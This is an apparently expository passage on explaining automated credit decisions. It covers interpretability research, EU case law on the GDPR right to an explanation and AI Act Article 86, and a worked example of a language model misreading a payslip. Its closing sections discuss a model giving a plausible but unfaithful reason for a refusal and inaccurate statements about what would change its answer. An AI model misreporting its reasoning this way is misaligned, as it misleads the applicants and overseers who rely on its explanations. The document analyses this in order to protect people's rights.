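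Tracing a short sum is much easier than explaining a whole model. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how early hopes of mapping all of a model's features faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. A feature that researchers had linked to "God" could respond to any loosely religious text, or even text with no obvious connection to religion.

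Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they do write may catch fewer problems. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and use monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Another reason is that the team has to investigate cases in which models behaved badly, which often requires finding out what in the context drove a decision.

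Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata (2026) is less cautious about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models, and that earlier work misread them as arbitrary mixtures of concepts. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of the units he examined had one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but not a sign that researchers will soon solve interpretability.

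Knowing what a neuron represents also doesn't show what it contributed to a particular answer. A model's internal activity might contain the amount from the file name just because the model had read it. To show that the amount affected total_due, a researcher would have to suppress that activity and see whether the output changed. This requires access to the model's internals, but anyone who can rename the file can test the same influence without it.

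## The right to an explanation in European law

Someone whose application a company has rejected usually can't check a model's stated reason by changing the input and running the model again, as the company can, so they have to ask for an explanation. In the European Union, two laws give people a right to one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, and its Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on listed high-risk AI systems. The GDPR right belongs to human beings, so a person can use it when a bank refuses their loan application, but a limited company could not use it to find out why a buyer's pipeline had rejected its invoice.

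### The refused phone contract

The leading case on the GDPR right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU interprets EU law when national courts ask it to and leaves them to decide the individual dispute. In this case, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

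The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not let her understand how it had produced her score. The decision became final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more.

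CK challenged the city's position in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert. In the expert's view, the agency had to disclose at least CK's data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the disclosure. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment was that she could not pay €10 a month.

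The Vienna court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful", and whether CK must be able to check whether it is true. The CJEU held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result.

The explanation is meant to help people use their rights under Article 22 of the GDPR to contest certain automated decisions, state their view and have a human being intervene. They can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough, because most people could not use either. A short, readable description such as "equal weighting" is too vague, because CK could not have worked out from it what had counted against her. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the agency used, however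 complex the system is. The agency must also explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had given her.

The CJEU said that for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use that term. The judgment does not require explanations to take this form.

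The CJEU gave CK fewer means of checking than she had asked for. She can see her personal data and verify them, and the explanation must describe what the agency actually did. But the court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum or give her a general right to see other people's scores for comparison.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. This procedure could also help verify explanations, because a judge who has the real method can compare it with the explanation the applicant received.

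German courts have also dealt with the trade secret defence. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, previewed four cases about how much SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, must disclose about its scores. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data and that a court in Dresden must rehear all four cases.

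In March 2026, SCHUFA simplified its score from about 250 data points to 12 criteria, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. The points for each criterion are published, so consumers can add up their scores themselves. The sum is easier to check than a written reason, but it will still be wrong if one of the 12 entries is wrong.

### When a pipeline's output counts as an automated decision

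Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might argue that its software only supplies a figure and that someone else decides, as SCHUFA did in an earlier case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, a bank had refused a loan because of SCHUFA's information, and the applicant had received only general information about the data behind her score.

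The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person scored. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Without such a rule, the bank and the scoring agency could each blame the other for a refusal, leaving the applicant without an explanation.

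Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

If a pipeline reads a payslip and its code then refuses the loan, the refusal is plainly automated, and the reading is part of the procedure. The decision probably isn't automated if an employee reads the payslip independently and weighs the whole application. Most disputes will concern employees who see a recommendation and usually follow it. The ruling sets no percentage for "draws strongly". It also concerned a probability that someone would pay their debts, so applying it to a single extracted income figure is an inference, though a reasonable one where that figure determines the outcome.

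Commentators expect a token review to make little difference. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* advises that the reviewer needs enough information, authority and ability to depart from the recommendation. It discusses a fine on a platform that had deactivated accounts without human assessment. The fine followed complaints from 171 people and is still open to appeal. It appears to be the €825 million fine on Uber that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links to Article 22. A bank could support its claim of real review with a log of the recommendations its staff had overruled. In the NEH case, the government could not name any recommendation that had been overruled.

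### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Under Article 86, the duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and not on the company that built it. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* differs from the GDPR right in several ways:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A person whose data the organisation processes | A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
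| Which decisions | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system |
| What the answer must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the data | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk systems, and Article 86 covers all of them except those for critical infrastructure. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A separate tool that only reads payslips might be exempt under Article 6(3), which excludes some listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Recital 53 gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow task that may qualify.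 The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a bank would struggle to rely on it for a pipeline that also judges whether the applicant can repay.

Article 86 can cover decisions that are not fully automated, such as one where a loan officer makes a real choice with the help of a score. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. For this reason, its practical effect will probably be limited, according to an academic commentary published by AlgoSoc. The SCHUFA ruling supports that view because it widened the range of decisions that count as automated under the GDPR, which leaves fewer for Article 86.

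The Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 applies. In July 2026, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but left the wording of Article 86 unchanged. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it.

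However, Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections, so the timetable leaves two readings possible. People may have had the right since August 2026, because Article 86 refers to Annex III directly. Or it may be that no system on the list legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, in which case the right would have no effect until then.

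Under the amended Article 111(2), published on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems put into service before the postponed rules take effect only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. On a literal reading, a private bank that introduces its loan system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

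The GDPR may change too, but its existing rights remain in force for now. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* announced the member states' position on amending it. The European Parliament has not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early Council draft dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22.

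### A loan refused over a misread payslip

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan with monthly instalments of €300. Her payslip shows net pay of €2,400, less an advance of €1,000, and a transfer of the remaining €1,400. A language model records the transfer as her monthly income. The bank's software allows instalments of up to 15% of income, which is €210 on the recorded figure and €360 on the correct one. It refuses the loan, and no employee looks at the application.

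The parser's log would show that all three amounts reached the model with the right labels, so the error arose in extraction. Both the bank's engineers and an authority investigating the bank would want this log. If the bank sent the applicant only the log, however, it would resemble the description of every step that the CJEU considered unhelpful.

A quote would help her much more. If the bank states that it recorded an income of 1,400.00 from the line "Transferred 1,400.00", she can see the mistake at once. The recorded income is also her personal data, so she can ask for it and have it corrected even without an explanation of the logic. But the quote doesn't contain the 15% rule, which she needs to tell whether the mistake affected the decision.

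Feature attribution might give the word "Transferred" a high score for the extracted amount. This could help an engineer rewrite the field description, but a list of word scores is not an intelligible explanation for a loan applicant. Weights for whole types of data, such as income and existing debts, come closer to what the German court expects of SCHUFA. In this example, the bank can read these weights directly from its rule, so it needs no attribution method.

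The bank would have approved the loan if it had recorded an income of 2,000.00 or more, because 15% of 2,000.00 is 300.00. This threshold is exact because code made the decision. The counterfactual fits the form of explanation that the CJEU mentioned, but on its own it would baffle an applicant who earns 2,400.00. She also needs to know what income the bank recorded.

If the bank asked the model to write the reason, the model might produce "Your income is too low for the requested instalments". This describes the rule fairly well but does not reveal the error. The model might instead cite a short employment history, which had no effect on the decision. The applicant would then send proof of employment, and the bank would refuse her again.

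A better letter would state that a language model had read her payslip and recorded a monthly income of 1,400.00 from the line "Transferred". It would add that the bank allows instalments of up to 15% of income, that an income of 2,000.00 would have been enough, and that no employee had reviewed the result. It would also tell her how to correct the figure and reach a person who can change the decision. This letter would probably satisfy both laws, and ordinary software could fill it in from the saved record without prompting the model for an explanation.

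### Could a plausible but unfaithful reason satisfy the law?

The words "actually applied" are the best argument that an invented reason could not satisfy the right to an explanation, because such a reason does not describe the procedure the bank used, however convincing it sounds. It also defeats the purpose of the right, since the applicant would contest something that had no effect on the decision. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if companies could supply false information. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly argues that an explanation under Article 86 must let people effectively challenge the decision. Article 86 does not contain the words "actually applied", but an explanation that misstates the main elements of a decision is hard to call "clear and meaningful".

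The opposing arguments are mostly about what happens in practice. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) argues that an explanation for a rejection can satisfy the law but tell the person little. It cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and German researchers who find that the most popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. In the payslip example, for instance, an attribution that gave income as the main reason for the refusal would be faithful to the bank's rule even though the income was wrong.

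Neither law sets a test for faithfulness or requires a company to publish evidence that its explanation is true. CK could see that something was wrong because her good score contradicted the refusal. If a bank's refusal letter gave a false reason that happened to fit the applicant's circumstances, she would have no such contradiction to alert her. Perhaps nobody would find out, even though the bank would be in breach of the GDPR on the ordinary meaning of the judgment.

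"Procedure and principles" need not mean the calculations inside a neural network, and the CJEU did not ask for the full algorithm. The bank can truthfully explain that the model took the wrong line without knowing why it did so. Explaining a decision is much harder if the model itself decides whether to lend, because the bank then has no written rule to report. It would have to find out which factors matter by changing them and running the model again. The record-matching tests showed that a model's statements about what would change its answer are sometimes wrong, so a bank that copied them into its letters without testing them would give some applicants false advice.
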